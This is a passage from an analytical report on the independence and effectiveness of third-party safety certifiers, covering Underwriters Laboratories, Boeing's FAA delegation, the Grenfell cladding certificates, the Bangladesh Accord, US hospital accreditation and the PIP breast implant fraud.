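William Henry Merrill, an engineer who worked on electrical safety at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894. Insurers and equipment makers paid for its early experiments, according to *Safety science expands to meet global threats*, a Scientific American article that UL sponsored. The insurers wanted accurate results because they paid for the damage when faulty wiring started a fire. Shops that sold a dangerous appliance risked lawsuits, and city inspectors needed a mark to look for instead of testing every lamp.

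These interests help explain how a certifier paid by manufacturers earned a good reputation. But insurers no longer pay for the work. *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* reports that by the late 1990s UL relied on testing and service fees from its clients. Since 2012, a for-profit company has done UL's testing.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires approval by a recognised laboratory for most electrical equipment at work. UL has many rivals for this business. Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) counted 19 recognised laboratories, including Intertek, and manufacturers could choose among them. A laboratory must have no ties to the makers or users of the products it certifies, according to OSHA's *Information on Submitting an Application*, but it still depends on makers for its fees.

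According to OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), a laboratory tests a sample against a published standard before letting the manufacturer put the laboratory's mark on the product. It then inspects each factory, typically two to four times a year, to check that the goods still match the sample. OSHA staff audited every laboratory's sites annually, and OSHA rules require the laboratories to pay for these audits.

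### How much safety evidence is there?

OSHA published that explanation because the European Commission had asked it to accept a manufacturer's own declaration of safety, as the EU does for many electrical goods. OSHA refused. Both sides had a strong reason to produce evidence, but they produced little. Commenters agreed that no data in America or Europe could show whether independently certified products were safer than uncertified ones.

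OSHA compared 2005 injury rates and found that about 0.46 in every 100,000 American workers lost three or more days to electrical injuries from equipment, against 0.87 in the EU. OSHA admitted that the two sets of records used different definitions, but thought the gap was a reason for caution. The gap is weak evidence that laboratory approval prevents injuries, because the rates for contact with electricity in general, 1.76 in the United States and 3.01 in the EU, were almost as far apart in proportion. If laboratory approval were the main cause, the American advantage should have been much larger for equipment than for electrical injuries as a whole.

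European inspectors had also found that 72% of the 226 portable lamps they examined failed at least one technical requirement. In a later study, they judged 58% of 210 extension leads unsafe enough to justify a ban or recall. The inspectors had picked types of product with bad records, so these figures don't show how often self-declared goods are unsafe in general. Nobody had tested a matching sample of certified American lamps for comparison.

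UL reported that first-test failure rates ranged from 14% for fire-protection equipment to 45% for lighting, and estimated that at least a fifth of the products it saw would otherwise have gone on sale with faults. The Commission replied that manufacturers submit prototypes expecting to correct them, and would make the same corrections without UL. The objection is fair, and UL was defending tests that it sells. A laboratory also loses little by failing a prototype, since the client will probably fix it and pay for another test. Data on how often laboratories withdraw their mark from products that are already selling well would be more informative.

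The best evidence concerns hair dryers. In the early 1980s they electrocuted about 18 Americans a year, mostly when a dryer fell into a bath. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, pressed UL to tighten its standard, and UL required protection against immersion in 1987 and strengthened the requirement in 1991. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) estimates that the changes cut the rate of these deaths by 96.6% and prevented about 280 by 2007. The estimate accounts for the number of dryers in use and the spread of household circuit interrupters, which would have saved some people anyway.

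This is strong evidence that the standard was good but weaker evidence for certification, because it can't show what would have happened if manufacturers had followed the same standard without laboratory checks. In 2011 the agency classed products that lack this protection as a substantial product hazard, which allows it to pursue recalls. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) explains that such a rule requires the agency to find that most of the industry already complies. So the private standard was already working well when it gained legal force, though a public agency had pushed for the standard.

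Manufacturers have deceived UL too. Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with the UL mark, and in 1980 its new owner disclosed that the company had obtained UL listings by deception. Federal investigators closed their inquiry in 1983, saying they lacked the data and money to establish how dangerous the breakers were. OSHA has also warned employers that some certification marks on products are not valid. The laboratories have a good reputation partly because they have not had a scandal on the scale of Grenfell, but nobody has measured how many dangerous products they approve.

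### Boeing employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers use their own employees to certify aircraft. The company pays these employees, but they represent the FAA when they do this work. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA officials supervised about 1,500 of them.

Two nearly new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, according to AP News' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

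A committee of the US House of Representatives published the fullest official account in September 2020. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model, so Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as nothing new. Minutes from 2013 show that employees worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an older system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

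In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about the test and did not tell the FAA, apparently without breaking any rule. They had much better access to information than an outside laboratory would have had, but that access did not benefit the public while the information stayed inside the company.

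The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives. Of the respondents, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such pressure could arise without anyone ordering them to approve something unsafe, because their managers, colleagues and careers were all at a company racing its European rival, Airbus, to get a new aircraft to market.

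The FAA could have asked harder questions. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds. Some FAA flight-test staff knew this, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

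Some official reviews blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and worth keeping. The FAA's acting head had told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. That is a practical reason to delegate routine work, but it does not justify the FAA's decision to delegate most of the judgement about a new system that could take control away from the pilots.

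In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, and most of the rest went to airlines. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots.

### What the FAA has handed back

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA approves each company employee who represents it, manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who put undue pressure on a representative can be fined. The FAA must also review critical design features itself before delegating decisions about them. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit of FAA representatives in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation. The panel found that some remained, for instance in decisions about representatives' pay and the order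 of layoffs.

Boeing has since regained less authority than some headlines implied. A type certificate approves a design, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft is fit to fly. Airways' *FAA restores Boeing authority 737 MAX 787 airworthiness* stresses that Boeing has regained only the authority to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA had taken over that task for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that its own findings about production quality and Boeing's were comparable, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

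Alternating weeks was a sensible test, and few regulators try anything like it before delegating. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the announcement did not include how many defects each side found. Good behaviour during a trial is weak evidence of how the company will behave in five years, when it may be late with deliveries and the FAA may be paying less attention.

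The FAA has kept more of the work of approving designs. When it approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical systems. It also required changes to the flight-control software.

A regulator that takes certification back from a company can still miss dangerous defects. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA was then issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself. Neither the FAA nor Boeing could easily have found the missing bolts in a final check, because an interior wall hid them. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's management of its factory and the FAA's failure to deal with repeated faults there.

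### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. It spread mainly because the tower was clad in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Arconic, the manufacturer, sold the panels in Britain helped by a certificate that the British Board of Agrément (BBA) had issued in January 2008. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, records that Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor in 2014 to support the panels' use.

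The Inquiry criticised all three private bodies involved in checking the manufacturers' products. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, ran fire tests on sample walls. The BBA, a nonprofit, assessed products and wrote certificates. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government recognises as the national accreditor, checked that laboratories and certifiers were competent.

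The BBA depended on what Arconic chose to show it. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into boxes called cassettes, and a 2004 test in France had shown that cassettes burned far worse. Arconic did not give the BBA that result, and the certificate covered both forms. The Independent reports that the Inquiry concluded Arconic had "deliberately concealed" the danger from the market. The Inquiry also blamed the BBA for incompetence and a habit of accommodating customers. When Arconic failed to answer requests for updated information, the BBA left the certificate in force.

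BRE's failure differed because its staff were present at the test. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, needed a full-scale fire test to sell its product for tall buildings. After the first attempt failed, Celotex added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors for a second test in May 2014. That test succeeded, but BRE's report didn't mention the boards. The NZ Herald quotes the Inquiry's finding that BRE "was complicit in that strategy". The Inquiry partly blamed BRE's wish to keep its customers, and noted poor practice dating back to 1991, six years before privatisation. Private ownership therefore can't be the whole explanation, although The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* presents it that way.

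Other people then relied on the certificates without checking the evidence behind them. In a passage of the final report reproduced by Hereford Voice, a colleague told an assessor preparing another organisation's approval of a building product that he could accept reliable third-party certification at face value. People regarded the BBA as reliable because UKAS had accredited it, but UKAS had relied heavily on the organisations it assessed to be candid. Each check made the next seem less necessary, so several layers of oversight depended on the same incomplete documents from the manufacturer.

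The companies and certifiers disputed parts of this account. Arconic's French subsidiary denied selling an unsafe product or misleading any certifier. Kingspan, which made about 5% of the insulation, apologised for past failings in its British business but said that they had not caused the fire. The BBA had told the Inquiry that Arconic deceived it, and BRE had denied that its staff knowingly helped Celotex to rig the test. The BBA's defence is true, but a certifier is of little use if it works only when its clients are honest, because honest clients least need checking.

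Building's *Construction's day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* reports that the Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator answering to one minister. The Inquiry also wanted this regulator to take charge of testing and certifying products. In February 2025 the government accepted the single regulator but not its role in testing and certification. Ministers argued that a regulator issuing certificates would have a conflict of interest of its own, because it would later have to judge whether those certificates had been right. They instead proposed stricter supervision of private certifiers and rules for all construction products, about two-thirds of which had been outside the existing regulations. In January 2026 they moved the Building Safety Regulator, which approves work on tall buildings, into a new body that is meant to become the single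 regulator.

The ministers had a reasonable point about conflicts of interest, but a state certifier would at least not lose income by refusing a certificate. Manufacturers will probably keep paying their certifiers under the government's plan, so much depends on how closely the new regulator examines the certifiers' work.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, a day after workers saw cracks in the walls. Western brands had been sending auditors to Bangladeshi suppliers for years. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a campaign group, almost every mass-fatality disaster in the country's garment industry happened in a factory that industry auditors had inspected repeatedly. Many of those audits were about working hours and child labour, and the auditors weren't engineers.

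Global unions and clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety a few weeks later. *Regulating factory safety in the Bangladeshi garment industry* (James, Miles and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked. Three union representatives and three company representatives sat on its steering committee, with a chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The Accord hired engineering firms to carry out the first inspections, and its own engineers, who numbered more than 100, returned to each factory every three or four months. Brands funded the system according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, and factory owners could not choose the inspector or withhold the fee.

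The committee could not tell the chief inspector when to inspect or what to publish, unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or misconduct. Anyone could read a factory's report online, which listed the repairs it needed and the deadline for each. If an owner refused to make repairs, the brands had to stop buying from that factory. The brands had agreed to pay prices that let owners afford the repairs. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the brand's home country. They brought two cases, and one brand settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

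James and colleagues report that by October 2016 the Accord had issued formal warnings to 472 suppliers and cut off 41. Its engineers had found nearly 120,000 defects and verified repairs to more than 60,000. The work was badly behind schedule. In spring 2016, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Three years after Rana Plaza* reported that only two of 1,667 factories had completed every repair on their lists. This is a harsh measure, since a factory missing one fire door counts the same as one that has done nothing, but it shows how far most factories were from being safe.

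Progress since then has been large but uneven. The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), a Bangladeshi body, took over the inspections in 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) shows the progress made by the end of June.

| Finding | Inspectors have verified the repair | Verified, or factory says it is ready to check |
|---|---|---|
| All fire, electrical and structural findings (156,325) | 81% | 88% |
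| Fire alarms and detection (3,324) | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression (2,896) | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers (23,871) | 13% | 73% |

The average hides slow progress on the expensive repairs that matter most in a fire. Thirteen years after Rana Plaza, nearly half of the faults in alarms and sprinklers still lacked a verified repair. The low figure for boilers is less worrying, because routine follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. By June 2026, owners had repaired or shut down all 641 boilers in which inspectors had found critical faults. Publishing both columns is good practice because it lets readers see how much of the claimed progress rests on the factories' word, which was not possible with a BBA certificate.

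### Did the Accord make workers safer?

James and colleagues conclude that private regulation can produce good results even where state regulation is weak. Their figures on repairs came from the Accord itself, and several brands and factory-owner representatives declined interviews. Factories were not randomly assigned to the Accord, so there is no close equivalent of the Gujarat experiment.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They compared garment workers with workers in other industries, in the main exporting districts and elsewhere, before and after the Rana Plaza collapse. Working conditions in the exposed factories improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large improvement. But the estimate covers everything that followed the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and a rival inspection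 scheme. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector*, explains that the index of working conditions combined measures such as sick leave, written contracts, injuries and harassment. The index did not measure whether buildings were structurally sound.

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the Accord's success to the unions' real share of control and the brands' legal duties. The rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, set up by Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies, did not give unions an equal share of control and placed lighter obligations on its members. Yet when it closed in 2018, the Alliance reported that its factories had finished 93% of their repairs, roughly what the Accord was reporting for its own. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* also found that both had improved conditions in many factories,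 though it warned that they were not "panaceas".

Both schemes sent engineers to factories, published their findings and could cut a factory off from its biggest customers. These shared features probably account for most of the repairs. Union control may have mattered more for how long each scheme lasted. The Alliance's members left after the five years they had promised, while the unions negotiated repeated extensions of the Accord.

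### The fight over the successor

Bangladesh's government and factory owners wanted the foreign inspectors to leave. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, reported that the government was pressing for a quick handover although its own inspectors were far behind at the factories they already covered. The compromise was the RSC, in which factory owners hold a third of the board seats, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months*. Unions feared that brands would no longer have binding duties as individual companies, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months*. In 2021 the unions secured a new agreement that kept those duties, and the RSC continued the inspections.

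Owners were given a third of the seats on the board, so the inspected industry helps govern its own inspectorate. The industry's influence showed in November 2025, when the RSC planned to hear workers' complaints about wages, contracts and union rights as well as safety. *BGMEA RSC at loggerheads over monitoring of labour rights issues*, in The Financial Express, reports that the owners' association told its members not to respond to the RSC's letters about the plan. The expansion was on hold by February 2026, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* and the updates published with it.

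The owners had an argument beyond self-interest. One told The Financial Express, in *RSC to expand activities beyond safety issues amid industry disagreement*, that the RSC should finish its safety work first, and the repair rates for sprinklers partly support this. But an owner who objects to complaints about unpaid wages is not a neutral judge of the RSC's priorities.

The current Bangladesh agreement runs until 31 December 2026. It covers 248 brands and 1,766 factories, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. In April, IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* described the global union's fear that brands would use the renewal to weaken the agreement. An inspectorate that depends on a contract can lose its powers when the contract ends, even if nobody has found fault with its work.

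### The same five questions

| | Recognised laboratories | Boeing 737 MAX | Grenfell cladding certificate | Bangladesh Accord, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker? | Manufacturer picks a laboratory | Boeing, with FAA permission | Manufacturer | Committee of brands and unions |
| Who pays? | Manufacturer | Boeing | Manufacturer | Brands |
| What can it see? | Samples and the factory | Almost everything | Largely what the manufacturer supplied | The factory, plus workers' complaints |
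| Who checks it? | OSHA | FAA | UKAS | The committee, and anyone who reads the reports |
| What if it errs? | OSHA can end its recognition | FAA can take back the work | UKAS can suspend accreditation | The committee can remove the chief inspector |

With both the American laboratories and the BBA, the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, and a higher body audits the certifier. The notified bodies that approve medical devices in Europe work in much the same way. Payment by the manufacturer therefore cannot by itself explain why the laboratories have a good reputation and the BBA a disgraced one. The laboratories run or supervise the tests themselves and return to the factory repeatedly, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to show them only its best result. They may also have been luckier, or been investigated less thoroughly.

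Of these checkers, only the Accord's engineers had both access and independence. Boeing's representatives could see nearly everything but depended on Boeing for their careers, while the BBA was a separate organisation but saw too little. The Accord's engineers got access because the brands could threaten to take their orders elsewhere if a factory owner refused them entry. A regulator can give a checker the same leverage by making access a condition of selling the product.

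### What disasters can and cannot show

Official inquiries are very good at showing how a failure happened because they can compel witnesses and read private emails. That is how the public learned about Boeing's simulator test and the boards in Celotex's test wall, neither of which a survey of certifiers would have uncovered. The mechanisms the inquiries found, such as a client withholding a bad result, also match what economists have measured in larger groups of auditors.

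Governments hold inquiries only after something has gone wrong, so inquiries can't show how often certifiers fail. Suppose that one certifier approves 100,000 products and ten of them kill someone, while another approves 1,000 and five of them do. Inquiries into those 15 products would find 15 failures of certification, and the first certifier would have the worse reputation, even though the second one's products would be 50 times as likely to kill someone.

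Even if investigators find commercial pressure behind every disaster, such pressure may not usually lead to disaster. More than a third of the Boeing representatives who answered the 2016 survey had felt undue pressure, yet most of the systems they approved have flown safely. Measuring how dangerous the pressure was would require comparing their decisions with those of representatives who felt none.

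A regulator could estimate a failure rate by buying certified products at random and retesting them, much as the Gujarat researchers did with pollution readings. If it tested 300 and found none dangerous, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 were dangerous would take about 30,000 tests that found no dangerous products. A regulator could afford that for extension leads, but companies release too few aircraft designs or frontier AI models to make it possible. For those, an overseer has to judge certifiers mainly by how they work, including what they were allowed to see and which bad results they reported before anybody was hurt.

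## Does private accreditation protect patients?

Hospitals provide a better test of private certifiers than aircraft or cladding. The United States has thousands of hospitals, and Medicare records what happens to their older patients whether or not anything goes wrong. Some hospitals pay a private accreditor while others rely on state inspections, so researchers can compare the two groups.

### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

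*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of privately accredited and state-inspected hospitals. It covers about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-inspected ones. The patients had one of 15 common medical conditions, such as pneumonia, or one of six operations. The researchers adjusted for each patient's age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, type and location.

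| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' experience were statistically significant, and patients' experience was better at the state-inspected hospitals. The 0.4-point difference in medical deaths would have met the usual threshold for significance, but the researchers had set a stricter one because they were comparing four outcomes. Accreditation could still save lives, since the data were compatible with a true difference of 0.1 to 0.8 points.

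The study also had no group of uninspected hospitals, so similar results could mean that private accreditors and state agencies protect patients equally well, or that neither protects them much.

The Joint Commission, which accredited most of these hospitals, rejected the findings. It replied that the researchers had compared "two radically different groups of hospitals", as Porter reports in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*. Two-thirds of the accredited hospitals had more than 100 beds, while 93% of the state-inspected ones had fewer. Larger hospitals tend to treat sicker patients. Over 80% of the operations at state-inspected hospitals were hip replacements, so the surgical comparison provided little evidence about the other five types of surgery.

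Much of this is fair. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for patients' other illnesses, but two patients with the same illnesses can differ greatly in how sick they are. Adjustment also works poorly when few hospitals in one group resemble those in the other.

The Joint Commission then multiplied the differences in the study by its roughly 3 million medical admissions and announced that its hospitals' patients had 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. This undermined its own argument, because if the two groups are too different to compare, the gap between them can't show how many lives accreditation saved.

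### Why causation is hard to establish

Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and those that do differ from the rest in ways that affect patients. The gap that researchers observe therefore has two parts:

observed gap = effect of accreditation + gap that would have existed anyway

The same difference in death rates could mean that accreditation did nothing or that it saved lives. Suppose the death rate is 0.4 percentage points lower at accredited hospitals than at unaccredited ones. If the accredited hospitals' extra money and staff would have produced that difference anyway, accreditation had no effect. But if their patients were sicker in ways the records missed, and without accreditation would have died at a rate 0.6 points higher than patients at unaccredited hospitals, then accreditation lowered the death rate by a full point.

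Ashish Jha, who co-wrote the study, thought the first kind of bias was more important. Jha told the Wall Street Journal that "wealthy, big hospitals" were more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expected them to have better outcomes (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). Jha was worried that the study still found such a small advantage.

The Joint Commission's own earlier study has the same problem. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared 2,917 hospitals that the Joint Commission accredited throughout 2004 to 2008 with 762 that it never accredited. It measured how often hospitals gave recommended care, such as aspirin for heart attack patients on arrival. Accredited hospitals started with higher scores and improved more, by 16.1 percentage points compared with 12.0 after adjustment. Mark Chassin, the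 Joint Commission's president, co-wrote the paper, but it acknowledges that accreditation may simply be "a marker" for other characteristics of good hospitals.

Its measures were also ones that a hospital can improve by keeping better records. One, for example, was advice to stop smoking, which a nurse can record in seconds. The Joint Commission had helped to develop the measures and required its hospitals to report them, so those hospitals were likely to do better on them than on other measures, even though the scores did not affect accreditation.

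Defenders of accreditation also point to the number of favourable studies. In a column for the American College of Surgeons, which helped found the Joint Commission, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published articles with statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. Counting articles gives a small study of one hospital the same weight as Lam's study of 4,400 hospitals, and journals and accreditors have more reason to publish favourable results than disappointing ones.

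A more careful review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021), screened 17,830 publications, kept 76 studies from 22 countries and found mixed results. Accreditation was associated with a better safety culture, closer adherence to recommended care and shorter hospital stays. It had no consistent relationship with readmissions or patient satisfaction. The findings on deaths conflicted, and staff in several studies reported more stress. The lead author worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor, which makes the cautious conclusion about deaths more credible.

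The only randomised trial among the 76 studies was published in 2003. It put half of 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, chosen at random, through an accreditation programme. Those hospitals went from meeting 38% of the accreditor's standards to 76%, while the others barely changed. Yet almost none of the separate measures of quality improved. The trial was small and fairly short, but its results are a reason not to treat compliance with an accreditor's standards as proof of better care.

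Two South Korean studies had more encouraging results on deaths. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that 30-day mortality among heart attack and stroke patients was lower after their hospitals gained accreditation than before. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* also found somewhat fewer deaths among heart attack patients at accredited hospitals, but no improvement in readmissions or length of stay. A before-and-after comparison avoids the differences between hospitals, but the improvement it finds may be due to medical progress that would have happened without accreditation.

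### Rival accreditors and inspection weeks

Competition made New York's garages and the bond-rating agencies more lenient, but a study of two competing hospital accreditors found few significant differences in patient outcomes. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, a newer competitor that visits every year instead of every three. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures: the death rate for heart failure patients was 11.1% at the Joint Commission's hospitals and 11.7% at DNV's. With 24 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

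Lam and colleagues adjusted for differences between the hospitals, which Kayfes did not, and also found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between Joint Commission hospitals and those accredited by its competitors. The choice of accreditor therefore seems to make little difference to patients. Competition could still be harmful, because hospitals would also have similar results if their accreditors copied each other's leniency.

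The most convincing evidence that inspection affects patients comes from comparing the same hospitals at different times. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a Joint Commission visit to three weeks after. Among patients admitted during the visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was about one death fewer per 800 admissions. Selection is unlikely to explain it, because the visits were unannounced and a hospital's wealth and size hardly change in a month.

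Staff apparently took more care while being watched, and the benefit did not last after the inspectors left. An accreditor that visits for a few days every three years can therefore help patients, but far too briefly for the effect to show up in a hospital's yearly death rate.

### What accreditors miss

Medicare's backchecks, which ran until 2020, offer another way to judge accreditors. State inspectors did them without knowing what the accreditor had found. If the inspectors found a serious fault that the accreditor had not reported, Medicare counted the accreditor's whole inspection as a miss. A fault was serious if it substantially limited the hospital's ability to give adequate care or endangered patients.

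In the 2019 fiscal year, accreditors missed at least one such fault in 42% of the hospital inspections that states repeated, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The rate was 34% for outpatient surgery centres and 8% for home health agencies. States rechecked only 99 of 3,332 accredited hospitals, so the true hospital rate could plausibly have been between about 32% and 52%.

State inspectors had already found serious faults in the 2003 fiscal year, when 23 of 71 accredited hospitals broke at least one of Medicare's 22 conditions. The National Health Policy Forum reported that the Joint Commission preferred to count conditions instead of hospitals, noting that the hospitals had met as many as 1,539 of a possible 1,562. That count makes the same hospitals look better, but patients can still be at risk in a hospital that meets 21 conditions if the one it fails is infection control.

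The 42% figure probably exaggerates accreditors' failures somewhat. A hospital can deteriorate in 60 days, and the second team was sometimes much larger. One hospital executive told the National Health Policy Forum that three accreditation inspectors had stayed three days, while nine inspectors spent five days on the follow-up. Two state teams visiting the same hospital would also sometimes disagree, and there is no baseline for how often. Even so, if much of the gap came from sending more inspectors for longer, the accreditors' visits were too limited.

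### Selling advice to the hospitals they judge

The Joint Commission also has an affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, that sells consulting and training to hospitals. A barrier known as a firewall is supposed to stop the affiliate from sharing what it learns about clients with the accreditation staff.

Public concern grew in September 2017, when the Wall Street Journal reported that about 350 hospitals had kept their accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's conditions. The article also drew attention to the accreditors' consulting work. CMS began an investigation and asked for comments the following year. About half of the 128 respondents, mostly accreditors and facilities that bought their advice, saw no conflict of interest. The other half, including patients' groups and one accreditor, did see one. Some of them pointed out that an accreditor might ignore faults to make its advice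 look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice.

CMS proposed new rules in February 2024 and published the final version in June 2026. Accreditors may not sell consulting to a facility before its first inspection or in the 12 months before a repeat one, but they may still do so during the first two years of a typical three-year cycle. CMS argues that advice soon after an inspection leads to lasting repairs, while advice just before the next one encourages quick fixes. This is sensible, but an accreditor inspecting a facility can still hope to sell it consulting afterward.

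The rule also bars an accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees from inspections of any facility in which they or their close relatives have an interest (CMS, 2026). Officials had recently found two inspectors who also worked for a facility that their accreditor was inspecting. CMS also observed that most accreditors' board members have ties to facilities that the accreditor approves, and that many run one. It asked the public whether this was a conflict of interest but proposed no ban.

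CMS wanted to use both backchecks and observers, but the final rule keeps only the observers. The American Hospital Association says the change will reduce the burden on hospitals, which will no longer face two full inspections within 60 days. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027.

The observers learn things that a repeat inspection would miss. In 30 trial visits in 2018 and 2019, they saw accreditors tick boxes instead of investigating, stick to a timetable when a problem needed more attention, and accept a hospital's word without checking. But the new score measures the share of Medicare's conditions that inspectors failed to examine, so a team could examine every condition, miss a dangerous fault and still get a perfect score. A team that examined 75 of the 100 conditions it should have examined would get a 25% disparity.

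In the trials, accreditors also knew in advance which visits would be observed, because the two teams had to arrive together. CMS found little sign that accreditors sent their best people. It says future visits should be unannounced, although it may have to be flexible about this. Even an ordinary team will probably be more careful with an official beside it, as hospital staff were during inspection weeks. Like Gujarat's pollution board, Medicare has reformed its system without keeping the backchecks.

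### The PIP breast implants

Europe relies even more heavily on private certifiers for medical devices, because no government agency approves most devices before they go on sale. Private certifiers called notified bodies, which manufacturers choose and pay, approve the riskier ones. Notified bodies will also check some AI systems under the EU's AI Act.

More than 300,000 women received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. From 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its paperwork. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always gave notice of its visits, and it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid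 the evidence before these visits.

The fraud ended in March 2010. Surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures, and inspectors from the French medicines agency went to the factory and found containers of the unapproved silicone. A British government review concluded in 2012 that the implants were at least twice as likely as others to rupture or leak, though it found no long-term danger such as cancer. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

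TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job had been to assess the quality system and documents, not to analyse the silicone. Both points were largely true, and they resemble the BBA's defence over Grenfell's cladding. Comparing how much medical silicone PIP bought with how many implants it sold would probably have exposed the fraud, but nobody had told TÜV Rheinland to do this, and PIP, its client, would not have welcomed it.

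PIP was bankrupt, so the women sued the certifier. German and French courts disagreed for years about whether it owed them anything.

- In Germany, a patient named Elisabeth Schmitt claimed €40,000. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They did have to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. Schmitt lost, because German judges found that TÜV Rheinland had received no such evidence.
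- In 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted, in a health insurer's case, that a notified body's duties exist partly to protect patients, so one that neglects them can be liable for the harm.
- In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018. The Paris appeals court found the certifier negligent in May 2021.

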